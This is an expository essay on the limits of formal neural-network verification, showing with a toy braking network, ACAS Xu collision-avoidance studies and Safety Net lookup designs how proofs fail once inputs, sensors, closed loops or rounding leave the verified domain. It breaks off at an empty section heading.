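# What a proof about a neural network promises when it is used outside the verified input domain

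## What a proof about a neural network says, and how its premises can fail

Formal verification of a neural network means proving mathematically that its outputs meet a stated condition, the *property*, for every input in a stated set, the *verified domain*. Engineers want such proofs for networks that guide aircraft, brake cars or read medical scans, because testing can only try a finite number of inputs. In operation, a network may receive inputs outside the verified domain, because weather changes, sensors break, and roads and patients differ from the ones the developer had in mind. What does the proof still guarantee for those inputs?

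By itself, a proof about a neural network guarantees nothing about inputs outside the verified domain. The theorem remains true even if the network behaves badly there. Any further assurance has to come from elsewhere, such as a reason to think the system will stay inside the domain, or a component that detects when it has left and hands control to a simpler controller.

Less obviously, a proof can also be no help when the input is well inside the verified domain, if the numbers that reached the network don't describe the world accurately.

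### The statement

For the purposes of a proof, a neural network is a function f that takes a vector (an ordered list) of numbers and returns another vector. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, builds this function out of small steps. An affine step multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds a constant. An activation step then bends the result. A popular activation, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A verification result about f has the form

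for every x in X, f(x) lies in Y

where X is the verified domain and Y the set of acceptable outputs. X is often an *input box*, meaning a lower and an upper limit for each input number.

A much-studied case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Albarghouthi describes one property that requires the network's score for doing nothing to stay below 1,500 whenever the intruding aircraft is slow and at least 55,947 feet away and the network's own aircraft is fast (the action with the lowest score wins). Proving this property does not prove that the aircraft will avoid a collision. Nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat or fly safely, so people prove narrower properties that they can write down, and Albarghouthi thinks that finding the right ones is harder than proving them.

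A toy network makes the rest easier to follow. It brakes a car. Its one input is the distance d, in metres, to whatever is ahead, and its one output is

b(d) = 1 − 0.05 ReLU(d − 20) − 0.5 ReLU(5 − d)

where positive b brakes and negative b accelerates. Let the input box be 5 ≤ d ≤ 20 and the property b ≥ 0.5. The proof is short. If d is at most 20, then d − 20 is not positive and the first ReLU returns 0. If d is at least 5, the second ReLU returns 0 as well. So b(d) = 1 everywhere in the box, comfortably above 0.5.

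Outside the box the picture is mixed:

| Reading d (metres) | Output b(d) | What the car does | In the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | accelerates | no |
| 3 | 0 | coasts | no |
| 4.5 | 0.75 | brakes | no |
| 5 to 20 | 1 | brakes hard | yes |
| 25 | 0.75 | brakes | no |
| 60 | −1 | accelerates | no |

At 3 metres, b(3) = 0, so the car does not brake when a driver would want it to. At 4.5 and 25 metres the network happens to satisfy the property, though the proof does not cover those readings. The formula is contrived, but a trained network also produces an output for any input of the right format, with no warning that the input is outside the verified domain. MathWorks' *Verification of Neural Networks*, the documentation of a commercial verification library, uses the example of a network that sorts images into "cat" and "cucumber". That network will probably label a picture of a dog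 "cat".

### How a verifier covers infinitely many inputs

There are infinitely many numbers between 5 and 20, so testing them one by one can't prove that a property holds for all of them, though a single bad input can disprove it. A verifier instead passes the whole range through the network at once, layer by layer. The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which uses the lowest and highest values that could enter each step to calculate the lowest and highest that could come out.

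Suppose the developer of the braking network tries the wider box from 4 to 30 metres. Then d − 20 runs from −16 to 10, so its ReLU runs from 0 to 10, and 5 − d runs from −25 to 1, so its ReLU runs from 0 to 1. Substituting the maximum of each ReLU gives b ≥ 1 − 0.05 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 0, which is too low to establish b ≥ 0.5. Yet the property is true on this box. The calculation was too pessimistic because it used both ReLUs' maximums together, although the first occurs only at d = 30 and the second only at d = 4. Albarghouthi calls intervals "non-relational" because they record a range for each quantity but not how the quantities depend on one another.

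Splitting the box at 20 fixes this. Between 4 and 20 the first ReLU is zero, so b is at least 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Between 20 and 30 the second ReLU is zero, and again b is at least 0.5. Both halves pass, so the whole box passes. Researchers call this procedure branch and bound. It computes bounds quickly, and where they are too loose, it divides the problem and tries again. Modern tools replace plain intervals with linear bounds, which keep track of some of the dependence that intervals lose.

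These methods now handle fairly large networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on thirteen tools and 3,373 problems in the main track, with networks of up to 138 million parameters. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 of the problems, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample (an input in the domain that breaks the property) in 1,182.

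*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as *sound* if every property it declares true is true, and as *complete* if it declares every true property true. Interval arithmetic without splitting is sound but incomplete, as the box from 4 to 30 showed. That is why MathWorks' tool has three possible answers, "verified", "violated" and "unproven", and why "unproven" is not evidence that the network is bad. Soundness is what matters for safety, but it isn't enough to make a verifier useful, since one that always answered "unproven" would be sound.

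Anyone who relies on a proof also relies on the program that produced it, and that program can have errors even if its method is sound on paper. In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools at least once gave a wrong answer or reported a counterexample without supplying it. The winner did so once, and the fourth-place tool did so 94 times.

### From the world to the input vector

The theorem is about vectors of numbers, not the lorries and rain that the car encounters. A sensor responds to the state of the world, preprocessing turns the sensor's signal into an input vector, the network computes an output, and the output becomes an action that changes the world.

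Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, study a simple chain of this kind. A camera on the right wing of a Cessna points down the runway while the aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second. The pictures come from a flight simulator. Software crops each picture, converts it to greyscale, shrinks it to 8 by 16 pixels and shifts the pixel values so that they average 0.5. From these 128 numbers, the network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline, p, and the angle between its heading and the runway, θ. A fixed rule, φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ, converts the estimates into a steering angle φ. The aircraft moves, and the camera takes its next picture.

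The steps that produce the network's input discard information. The averaging step, for example, can turn a scene and a uniformly brighter version of it into the same 128 numbers. The properties people want to prove also differ from those a verifier accepts. "The aircraft stays on the runway" is a statement about p and θ, which are easy to give sensible limits. The network's input has 128 dimensions, and stating the verified domain there would require defining all the pixel patterns that look like a runway.

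Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, call this mismatch the embedding gap. It appears even in trivial cases. If a yes-or-no switch is encoded as 0 or 1, the usual input box runs from 0 to 1 and includes values like 0.97 that the switch never produces. Including such meaningless inputs makes a proof harder to get but doesn't make it unsafe. Leaving out inputs that do occur is a more serious mistake, and it is hard to rule out for images.

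According to Cordeiro and colleagues, a proof about a whole system needs three steps. The first proves a property of the network, the second shows that this property carries over to the network together with its pre- and post-processing, and the third shows that a system built around them behaves as required. Of the eight tools they compared, only Vehicle, a specification language, dealt with the embedding gap.

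### From the model to the deployed system

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, a survey of assumptions in research on computer-controlled physical systems, compress the missing link into one line:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

⊨ means "satisfies". On the left, m is the mathematical model, x is the material that went into it at design time, such as training data, and Ĝ is the guarantee proved about them. On the right, w is the real system, e is the environment it operates in, and G is the guarantee people want. A is the assumption that connects the two sides. It is a claim about how the model matches reality, so it applies to u, which stands for w, e, m and x together. The formula means that a guarantee about the model, together with its assumptions, yields a guarantee about the deployed system. Such an assumption is a *premise* of the proof,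 a condition that must hold in the real system for the proved statement to apply to it.

For the braking car, Ĝ is the theorem that b ≥ 0.5 for every reading from 5 to 20. Let A be the assumption that the sensor is never wrong by more than half a metre and that the car's computer evaluates b exactly. If an obstacle's true distance is between 5.5 and 19.5 metres, the reading must lie between 5 and 20, so the network commands a braking level of at least 0.5. This conclusion is G, which is about the true distances of obstacles, whereas Ĝ is about sensor readings. The range in G is half a metre shorter at each end to allow for the sensor's error.

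Li and colleagues describe an assumption as a necessary condition for the guarantee, and write that without it guarantees "remain abstract and disconnected from the reality". Their formula supports a slightly weaker claim. It is an implication, so when the assumption A is false, it doesn't establish whether the guarantee G holds. For example, if the sensor is off by 2 metres and the obstacle is 12 metres away, the reading is 10 or 14 metres and the car brakes as it should. G can still hold when A is false, but the theorem no longer gives a reason to expect it.

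### How the premises fail

The simplest failure is an input outside the verified domain. The proof does not cover an obstacle at 3 metres, even if the distance is measured perfectly, and the car coasts. Snow on the lens or an unfamiliar road surface can cause the same failure in a camera-based system by producing pixel values outside that system's verified domain. The failure is easy to notice when the input is a single number with a lower and an upper limit.

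An input that stays inside the box but misrepresents the world is much harder to notice. Suppose the road is clear for 60 metres but a faulty sensor reads 15. The network computes b(15) = 1 and the car brakes hard on an open road, perhaps with another car close behind. With a correct reading it would have accelerated, since b(60) = −1. The theorem still holds, because the input was between 5 and 20 and the output was at least 0.5. The half-metre limit on sensor error is the premise that failed. This can't be detected from the input alone, because a 15 from a broken sensor is the same number as a 15 from a working one, so a check that the reading is inside the box would pass. One response is to include a mathematical model of the sensor in the proof, which replaces this premise with the premise that the model is accurate.

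Inputs can also fall between verified regions. For images and other complex inputs, the verified domain is rarely one large box. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that it usually consists of small regions around the training examples, which approximate the inputs the network will receive, and a new input may not fall in any of them. These regions can be very small. MetaRoom, one of the competition benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe, covers movements of an indoor robot's camera on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, or rotations of 0.00025 degrees. A one-millimetre slip of the camera would be about a hundred times larger than the movements covered.

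Some pieces also go unproved. Another benchmark includes a network trained specifically to be easy to verify, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The network classifies 83.54% of the test images correctly, but the verifier could prove for only 66.04% of the test images that the answer stays correct when each pixel changes by up to 2 brightness steps out of 255. The equivalent in the toy example would be a developer proving the property from 5 to 12 metres and from 13 to 20, and the car then reading 12.5. The formula shows that b happens to be 1 there, but nobody can see such a thing from the weights of a large network.

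Another difficulty arises in a closed loop, where each output affects the next input. The braking theorem is about single readings, and a series of correct outputs can still lead to inputs that the analysis did not cover. Suppose b = 1 slows the car by 6 metres per second every second, with other values in proportion. A stationary obstacle comes into view at 20 metres while the car is doing 15 metres per second (54 km/h). Full braking throughout would stop the car with 1.25 metres to spare. The network does brake fully, as proved, until the distance is 5 metres, when the car is still moving at 6.7 metres per second. Below 5 metres, the input is outside the verified box. The braking fades, disappears at 3 metres and turns into acceleration, and the car hits the obstacle at about 7.7 metres per second. No sensor failed, and every output between 20 and 5 metres satisfied the property, which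 guarantees a minimum level of braking but not that the car stops in time.

Closed-loop verification tries to prove the latter kind of statement. Katz and colleagues divide the possible states of the taxiing aircraft into small cells and use a verifier to find all the steering commands the network could give in each cell. A model of the aircraft's motion then shows which cells those commands can lead to. A cell is safe if no sequence of cells starting from it leads off the runway. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the method can include cells the aircraft would never reach. The same method would have exposed the braking network, as long as speed was part of the state. But closed-loop proofs have premises too. In the taxiing proof, the model of motion assumes a constant speed of 5 metres per second, so the proof does not cover an aircraft that taxis faster.

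Some analyses cover an entire state space. The cersyve benchmark in the 2026 competition requires this for control tasks with two to six state variables. Its proposers say that most other benchmarks check only small sets around data samples, or part of the state space.

Last, the arithmetic on the deployed computer may differ from the arithmetic in the proof. Verifiers generally reason about real numbers, but computers round. In an example from Szász and colleagues, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. The order of operations also matters, and parallel hardware can change it from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues therefore separate theoretical soundness, which concerns the real-number network, from practical soundness, which concerns the network that runs on the computer. They prove that a verifier can be theoretically sound without being practically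 sound. The competition's organisers had to choose one version of one software package to decide whether counterexamples close to the border were valid.

Rounding matters more when the proved property holds by a smaller margin. If the car's processor stores weights in steps of 1/16, the weight 0.05 becomes 0.0625. This changes nothing on the original box, where that weight multiplies zero. But on the wider box, from 4 to 30 metres, the property held with no margin, and rounding makes b(30) = 0.375, so the theorem is false for the network in the car.

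Measurements on real networks are fairly reassuring. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a method that bounds how fast an image classifier's outputs can change, and uses that bound to prove that its answer stays the same within a given distance, or radius, of an image. For three normally trained networks, he found certificates that rounding made false, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the radii people normally use, 0.141 to 0.3, his search found no false certificates for the test images. He could produce false certificates at those radii by deliberately altering the weights, and the certifier could not distinguish the altered networks from the normal ones. The normal networks were safe because their rounding errors were tiny, which Murray calls "a property of the model's arithmetic that the certifier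 never examines".

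## The view that the proof promises nothing outside its domain

Except for rounding, the failures described so far leave the theorem true but remove the reason to rely on it. The simplest response is to claim only what the proof covers. On this strict view, it is misleading to say "the braking network is verified", and one should say instead that "the network commands b ≥ 0.5 for every reading from 5 to 20 metres".

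The logical case for the strict reading is that a verification result is a conditional, so it is true of any input outside the verified domain, whatever the network does there. If someone changes the braking network's weight of 0.5 to zero, the car brakes fully at every distance up to 20 metres, including 1 metre, where the original network accelerates. The proof for the box from 5 to 20 metres is the same for both networks, line by line, because the ReLU that this weight multiplies is zero throughout the box. Someone who knew only the theorem therefore could not tell which network was in the car.

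### The ACAS Xu networks

The ACAS Xu networks show how much an accurate claim can leave uncovered. Large airliners carry TCAS, a system that helps prevent mid-air collisions. ACAS X is a newer family of such systems, and ACAS Xu is its version for unmanned aircraft. Its designers worked out the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. An early prototype replaced the table with 45 networks that need less than 3 megabytes.

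In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) describe the system's seven inputs: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading relative to the aircraft's own, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five possible advisories are clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left and weak right (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (3 degrees per second). The last two inputs select one of 45 networks, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine time values. Each network takes the other five inputs and has 300 ReLUs.

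Reluplex, the team's verifier, searches for a counterexample. Each ReLU is either on, passing its input through, or off, returning zero. With all 300 fixed, only linear equations and inequalities would remain, which a standard algorithm called simplex can solve. But there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Reluplex instead lets a ReLU's input and output break this rule temporarily, repairs the violations one at a time, and tries the on and off cases separately only for a ReLU it has repaired five times. Splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest. The method is sound in theory, but the program used rounded arithmetic, and the team acknowledged that its safeguards against rounding errors did not guarantee soundness.

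The team checked ten properties:

| Property | Situation | Required output | Networks | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | intruder distant and much slower | clear of conflict scores at most 1,500 | 45 | held for 41, timed out for 4 |
| 2 | same as property 1 | clear of conflict is never the worst option | 36 | held for 1, failed for 35 |
| 3 | intruder straight ahead and approaching | clear of conflict is not the best option | 42 | held |
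| 4 | intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower | clear of conflict is not the best option | 42 | held |
| 5 | intruder near, approaching from the left | strong right | 1 | held |
| 6 | intruder at least 12,000 feet away | clear of conflict | 1 | held |
| 7 | large vertical separation | no strong turn | 1 | timed out |
| 8 | large vertical separation, after weak left | clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | failed |
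| 9 | intruder near, after weak right | strong left | 1 | held |
| 10 | intruder at least 36,000 feet away | clear of conflict | 1 | held |

The 35 failures of property 2 were acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so one that has just advised a turn may keep advising it even when the intruder is far away. The failure of property 8 was a real disagreement with the lookup table, and the team planned to fix it by retraining the network.

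The short descriptions in the table make the properties sound broader than they are. Property 3 in full, with distance ρ in feet, the intruder's direction θ and relative heading ψ in radians, and speeds in feet per second, is:

if 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then clear of conflict does not have the lowest score.

In property 3, then, the intruder is within 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and flying almost directly at the aircraft, and both are fast. The full input ranges, which property 7 uses, are distances from 0 to 60,760 feet, all angles, own speeds from 100 to 1,200 and intruder speeds from 0 to 1,200. Property 3 covers 0.49% of the distances, 1.9% of the directions, 0.66% of the headings and 20% of each speed range. Multiplying these fractions gives about one part in 40 million of the input space.

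Volume is a crude measure of coverage, since much of the input space describes encounters that pose no threat. But property 3 also leaves out threatening encounters, such as a head-on intruder at 1,900 feet or one flying at half the speed. Property 7 was the only one of the ten to cover the whole input space of its network, and Reluplex could not prove or disprove it.

Property 3 also falls far short of showing that flight is safe. The aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so from 1,800 feet apart they meet in less than a second. A strong turn would move an aircraft only about 22 feet sideways in that time. The property usefully rules out an absurd answer, but a network can satisfy it and still have given bad advice for the previous minute.

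### From single advisories to whole encounters

Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues later tested whether the advice keeps aircraft apart. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019), they worked out where each advisory is safe to give, then used Reluplex to look for advisories given outside those regions. They found thousands in a network trained on a made-up collision-avoidance policy.

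Two closed-loop studies of the ACAS Xu networks reached different but compatible results. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) found the system unsafe. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* (2023) examined five of the 45 networks, the ones for aircraft at the same altitude, and guaranteed safety in every scenario it proposed. Both results can be true because a system can be safe in a chosen set of scenarios and unsafe in others. They appear to conflict only if the 2023 guarantee is read as covering scenarios outside that set.

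*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) introduces VerSAILLE, a method for proving safety in the closed loop. It starts from a *control envelope*, a rule that states which actions are acceptable in each situation. For a car following another, the envelope always allows full braking, and allows gentler actions only while there is still room to brake later. A proof in a logic for physical systems establishes that any controller that keeps to the envelope avoids a crash for as long as it runs, if it starts in a set of states called the *invariant*. VerSAILLE then derives the requirement that, in every state in the invariant, the network outputs an action the envelope allows. If a verifier proves that the network meets this requirement, the envelope's safety proof also applies to the network.

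Such properties usually involve squares and products (for example, braking distance grows with the square of speed), but standard verifiers accept only linear conditions. A companion method, Mosaic, therefore splits the problem into linear pieces and checks any apparent counterexamples against the exact conditions.

Teuber and colleagues tried this on eight networks for vertical collision avoidance, each used after a different previous advisory. They assumed an intruder in level flight and covered height differences of up to 8,000 feet, vertical speeds of up to 100 feet per second, and 6 to 40 seconds until a possible near mid-air collision. Only the networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed. The other six had between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples each. In one counterexample, the network advises a descent at 1,500 feet per minute or more after the aircraft has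 been told to climb at that rate or more, and a near mid-air collision follows six seconds later. In another, the advisory changes from a descent to a climb, with the same result.

Even the two passes do not cover clear-of-conflict advisories or encounters that start outside the invariant. When the intruder was climbing or descending, a partial search found counterexamples for both networks. Because each advisory determines which network gives the next one, an encounter can also begin with a safe network and pass to an unsafe one.

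The vertical networks show that a network with sensible-looking advice can fail over a whole encounter, but none of this is evidence about a system in service. The networks come from an open-source project that *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) describes as "loosely modeled" on the vertical logic of ACAS X, and they are not among the 45 that Reluplex checked.

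VerSAILLE gave a better result for cruise control. One network produced unsafe actions for about 3% of its inputs, and these caused crashes. Teuber and colleagues retrained the network with extra practice in the unsafe regions. After two rounds they could prove it safe for a trip of any length, except when the cars were almost touching, where an emergency braking controller could take over. Most closed-loop tools cover only a fixed period, so time is part of the verified domain too. The team tried four such tools on this problem. Three proved nothing, and the fourth proved 0.1 seconds of safety for 0.009% of the states.

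In another aircraft study, Collins Aerospace used Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, to analyse a network that Boeing had trained by trial and error in simulation to steer around an intruding aircraft and return to its route. Cofer (2023) reports in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that the network always turned away from the intruder when the two aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart. But it could fail to turn away from an incoming intruder at 2,000 metres, the minimum permitted distance. The first result therefore does not show that the network turns away whenever another aircraft is close. The analysis covered selected situations, with some angles held fixed in each, and Cofer lists "Coverage of input space?" as a question without answering it.

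### Premises that authors leave out

An honest claim includes its premises as well as its input box, but published work often omits the premises that matter most in operation. Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers dated 2014 to 2024. Of these papers, 43 were on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance, meaning methods that check or correct a system while it runs. They labelled each assumption with one or more subjects, such as sensing, timing or human behaviour, and each guarantee by purpose, then counted which kinds appeared together.

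Over half the labels (53.8%) concerned modelling, mainly how the mathematical model simplifies the system and whether it is accurate. Sensing and perception together made up only 8.5%. Safety was the most common type of guarantee, but perception assumptions had a smaller share in safety guarantees than in performance guarantees. Assumptions specific to neural networks were also rare. Most papers that used a network treated it like any other mathematical function, so a reader can't tell which of the network's features the guarantee depends on.

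A sensing assumption can be precise. Yang and Ozay, whose paper is in the sample, prove safety assuming that at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing. An engineer can check whether a real sensor meets this condition.

People assigned the survey's labels by hand, and Li and colleagues warn that their broad label for abstraction may include some sensing assumptions. Page limits may also explain why some papers leave assumptions out. The counts are therefore better evidence of how researchers write than of what engineers of deployed systems overlook. Still, a reader who wants to know whether a published guarantee applies to a particular camera will often find no stated assumptions to check the camera against.

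Li and colleagues make four recommendations. Authors should state whether a guarantee depends on where the system starts and, if so, describe the set of starting states. They should give the conditions on sensing and perception, such as limits on noise, delay and missed detections, and show how the result changes as these tighten or loosen. They should report basic facts about the network, such as how fast its output can change and the limits of its operating domain. And they should express random uncertainty in a standard form:

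Pr_D[Pr_Ω[guarantee] ≥ 1 − α] ≥ 1 − δ

The inner probability is over runs of the system, and the outer one is over the data the developers collected. With α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula means that if they repeated the data collection many times, in at least 95% of those repetitions the guarantee would hold on at least 99% of runs.

### Acting at the boundary

An operator could agree with all of this and still find it useless. Suppose an aircraft is in the situation of property 3, except that the intruder is 1,900 feet away. The proof doesn't cover this case, but the network still gives advice, and a person or another system has to decide whether to follow it. The strict reading makes no distinction between 1,801 feet and 40,000 feet, but any engineer would. Cofer writes that developers need to examine, among other things, how a system responds near the boundary of its design domain before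 they can rule out unintended behaviour.

One can often prove something about inputs just outside the box, as with the braking network's wider box from 4 to 30 metres. A defender of the strict reading can accept this as a new theorem with a larger domain. That domain also has a boundary, and at 3.9 metres, just outside it, the output is 0.45 and the property fails.

Good test results are a weaker substitute for a proof. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer a simulated airship around obstacles in gusty wind, and the airship completed a trial of 30,000 time steps without a crash. Verification then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. These had not shown up in the trial because they led to a crash only after rare sequences of gusts.

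The better reply is that the operator can at least test a named premise. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) proves that networks inspired by ACAS X keep aircraft safe as long as the aircraft's motion stays within stated bounds. Loosening those bounds made some encounters potentially unsafe, and the paper shows how to modify the controllers to restore the guarantee, for instance by lowering the penalty for issuing an alert. Because the bounds are written down, an operator can also compare them with the way real aircraft fly.

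I think this reply succeeds for decisions made in advance, such as which aircraft may use the system and in what airspace.

It helps less during an encounter. An aircraft that is already outside the verified domain needs another source of guidance, such as a lookup table that takes over from the network, and the proof cannot supply one.

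## The view that the domain can be specified completely and checked throughout

A developer can also try to make the verified domain cover every input the network can receive. If those inputs come from a finite list, checking every item on the list achieves this.

In principle, every possible input to a digital system can be listed, because computers store numbers with limited precision, but the list is much longer for some systems than for others. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), a standard on using formal methods to assess neural networks, puts the number of possible colour images with n pixels at up to 256³ⁿ. Even the taxiing aircraft's greyscale images, at 8 by 16 pixels, have about 10³⁰⁸ possible versions if each pixel has 256 levels. A collision-avoidance system, however, has only a few inputs, such as distance and bearing, so with a sensible step size for each, a computer can go through every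 combination.

### How a Safety Net works

A Safety Net is a neural network combined with a small lookup table of corrections. To build one, the developer needs a reference table that gives the right answer at every point of a grid.

Suppose the braking network is checked against a reference table that covers every whole metre from 0 to 60 and has the car brake at 25 metres or less. The network counts as braking when b is at least 0.5. The developer runs the network at all 61 distances and finds that it brakes from 4 to 30 metres. Its output differs from the table at nine distances, 0 to 3 metres and 26 to 30 metres, so the developer stores those nine with the table's answers. In the car, a check module rounds each sensor reading to the nearest metre and looks it up in the store. If the distance is there, the module returns the stored answer. Otherwise it runs the network.

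A reading of 3.2 metres rounds to 3, which is in the store, so the car now brakes where it used to coast. The network and the store together match the table at all 61 distances, although the network alone was wrong at nine, and a network that was wrong at more distances would only need a longer store.

In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) built Safety Nets for HCAS and VCAS, two open-source systems modelled on early prototypes of the ACAS X family. HCAS, which advises turns, has 40 networks, one for each combination of eight time values and five previous advisories. Each network takes as input the distance to the intruder, its bearing and its relative heading. VCAS, which advises climbs and descents, has nine networks, one for each previous advisory. Each takes the height difference, the two vertical speeds and the time until the aircraft are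 closest.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points where the network matches the table (average) | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of all networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of all stores | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

With the stores added, agreement is 100% on the grid. The team trained each network on the whole grid and tested it on the same points. Memorising the grid is the aim, because the network will never receive any other input. Testing on training data is normally bad practice, because a network can memorise that data and still fail on new inputs. The system takes 20 to 46 microseconds to produce an advisory on an ordinary processor, which is fast enough for ACAS X, which needs one per second.

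The savings in memory are less convincing. Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB that a table-based ACAS X needs, but that table covers far more situations than HCAS and VCAS do. A Safety Net returns one advisory per grid point, and a plain list with one byte per point could store the same advisories in about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS. That is less than either Safety Net as built, though the team estimates that a more compact file format would bring the VCAS Safety Net down to about 20 MiB. The guarantee comes from the comparison with the table, and the network is barely needed on a grid this small.

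The design goes back to *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021), which also checked the space between grid points. The paper divided this space into boxes with grid points at the corners and used verifiers to work out which advisories the network could give anywhere in each box. A box passed if the table gave each of those advisories at one of the corners. Boxes that failed, or that the verifiers could not settle, went into the store. This method covers a distance such as 5,432.1 feet without rounding. The agreement is looser, however, because if the table advises a left turn at one corner and a right turn at another, the network may advise either one anywhere in the box.

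Checking continuous boxes also takes a lot of computation. Damour and colleagues fixed the time value at zero and the speeds at 438 feet per second for the aircraft and 414 for the intruder, which left 304,000 boxes. A fast verifier handled most of them in about 15 minutes, and slower ones took two to three days on the rest. Letting the speeds vary would have produced about 37 billion boxes. The team chose high speeds because they are usually the worst case and slower aircraft mostly get similar advice, which is a reasonable engineering judgement but not part of the proof.

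### What full agreement leaves out

Christensen and colleagues are open about how much smaller their domain is than that of a real system:

| Condition | HCAS or VCAS | ACAS X standards |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of each aircraft (HCAS) | 200 ft/s, or about 118 knots | 0 to 600 knots |
| Distance (HCAS) | up to 56,000 ft | up to about 85,000 ft head-on |
| Vertical speed (VCAS) | up to 6,000 ft per minute | up to 10,000 ft per minute |
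| Height difference (VCAS) | up to 8,000 ft | up to 10,000 ft |

They call the result "a methodological demonstration on a faithful but reduced surrogate". Of these limits, the fixed speed matters most.

Suppose two aircraft at the same altitude are 5,000 feet apart and flying straight at each other, each at 250 knots, or about 422 feet per second. The distance, the bearing of zero and the relative heading of 180 degrees are all on the HCAS grid, so the system does not need to round them. Suppose also that the table first advises a strong turn, of 3 degrees per second, at this distance.

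At the table's speeds, the aircraft close at 400 feet per second and would meet in 12.5 seconds. A strong turn moves an aircraft about 790 feet sideways in that time. If both fly at 250 knots, they close at 844 feet per second and would meet in 5.9 seconds, so the same turn moves an aircraft only about 385 feet. Engineers usually count a pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically as a near mid-air collision, so the advice that prevents one at the table's speeds fails at 250 knots.

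The Safety Net's output matches the table, as its developers promised, but the table describes an encounter between two slower aircraft. The network's three inputs don't reveal the mismatch because none of them is a speed.

Christensen and colleagues argue that a simple range check can detect any state outside the specified domain. Their specification lists both aircraft's speeds and permits only 200 feet per second for each. A check that enforced this literally would reject almost every real encounter, since few aircraft fly at exactly that speed. If the system instead rounded each speed to the nearest permitted value, as it does with other inputs, it would treat a speed of 422 as 200 and continue.

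The shorter range reduces warning time. Two aircraft flying head-on at 600 knots each close at about 2,025 feet per second, so they have 42 seconds before they meet if they start 85,000 feet apart and 28 seconds if they start 56,000 feet apart.

Rounding to the HCAS grid can also shift a distant intruder by 4,000 feet, because the distance steps grow from 25 feet at very close range to 8,000 feet beyond 40,000 feet. Bearings come in steps of 9 degrees. An intruder 13,000 feet away and 4 degrees to the left, flying in the opposite direction on a parallel track, would pass about 900 feet to the left if neither aircraft turned. Rounding puts it directly ahead, where the table may advise a turn to either side, and a left turn would take the aircraft across the intruder's path.

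Unlike the Safety Net, the original tables interpolated between the scores of neighbouring grid points, so the Safety Net can give different advice from the system it replaces at any state between grid points. Christensen and colleagues describe the change as deliberate and leave a guarantee for the continuous space to future work.

Even on the grid, "correct" means "the same as the table". Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022), in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, argue for certifying the earlier ACAS Xu design on this basis. If the table is the specification, matching it everywhere amounts to exhaustive verification. The argument is fair when the table belongs to an accepted standard. But the table comes from an optimisation over a mathematical model of how aircraft move, and a mistake in that model would carry over into the Safety Net.

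A supporter of complete checking can answer much of this by extending the grid. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a grid for the full range of ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion points for each part of the system. At 20 microseconds per point, checking one part would take less than seven hours. Storing the corrections would be harder. If the networks still failed at 0.35% of the points, and each correction took 21 bytes (five four-byte coordinates and one byte for the advisory), the corrections for 40 parts would need about 3.5 gigabytes. A current flight management computer has 512 megabytes. Better compression might make the corrections fit, but a finer grid would need more storage, since halving the step size of five inputs multiplies the number of points by 32.

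For collision avoidance, the difficulties seem practical. An engineer can list the missing variables, add them to the grid and estimate how much computation the larger grid would need. But the approach requires the list to be complete, and checking the grid cannot show that it is.

### Arguing for completeness when there are many conditions

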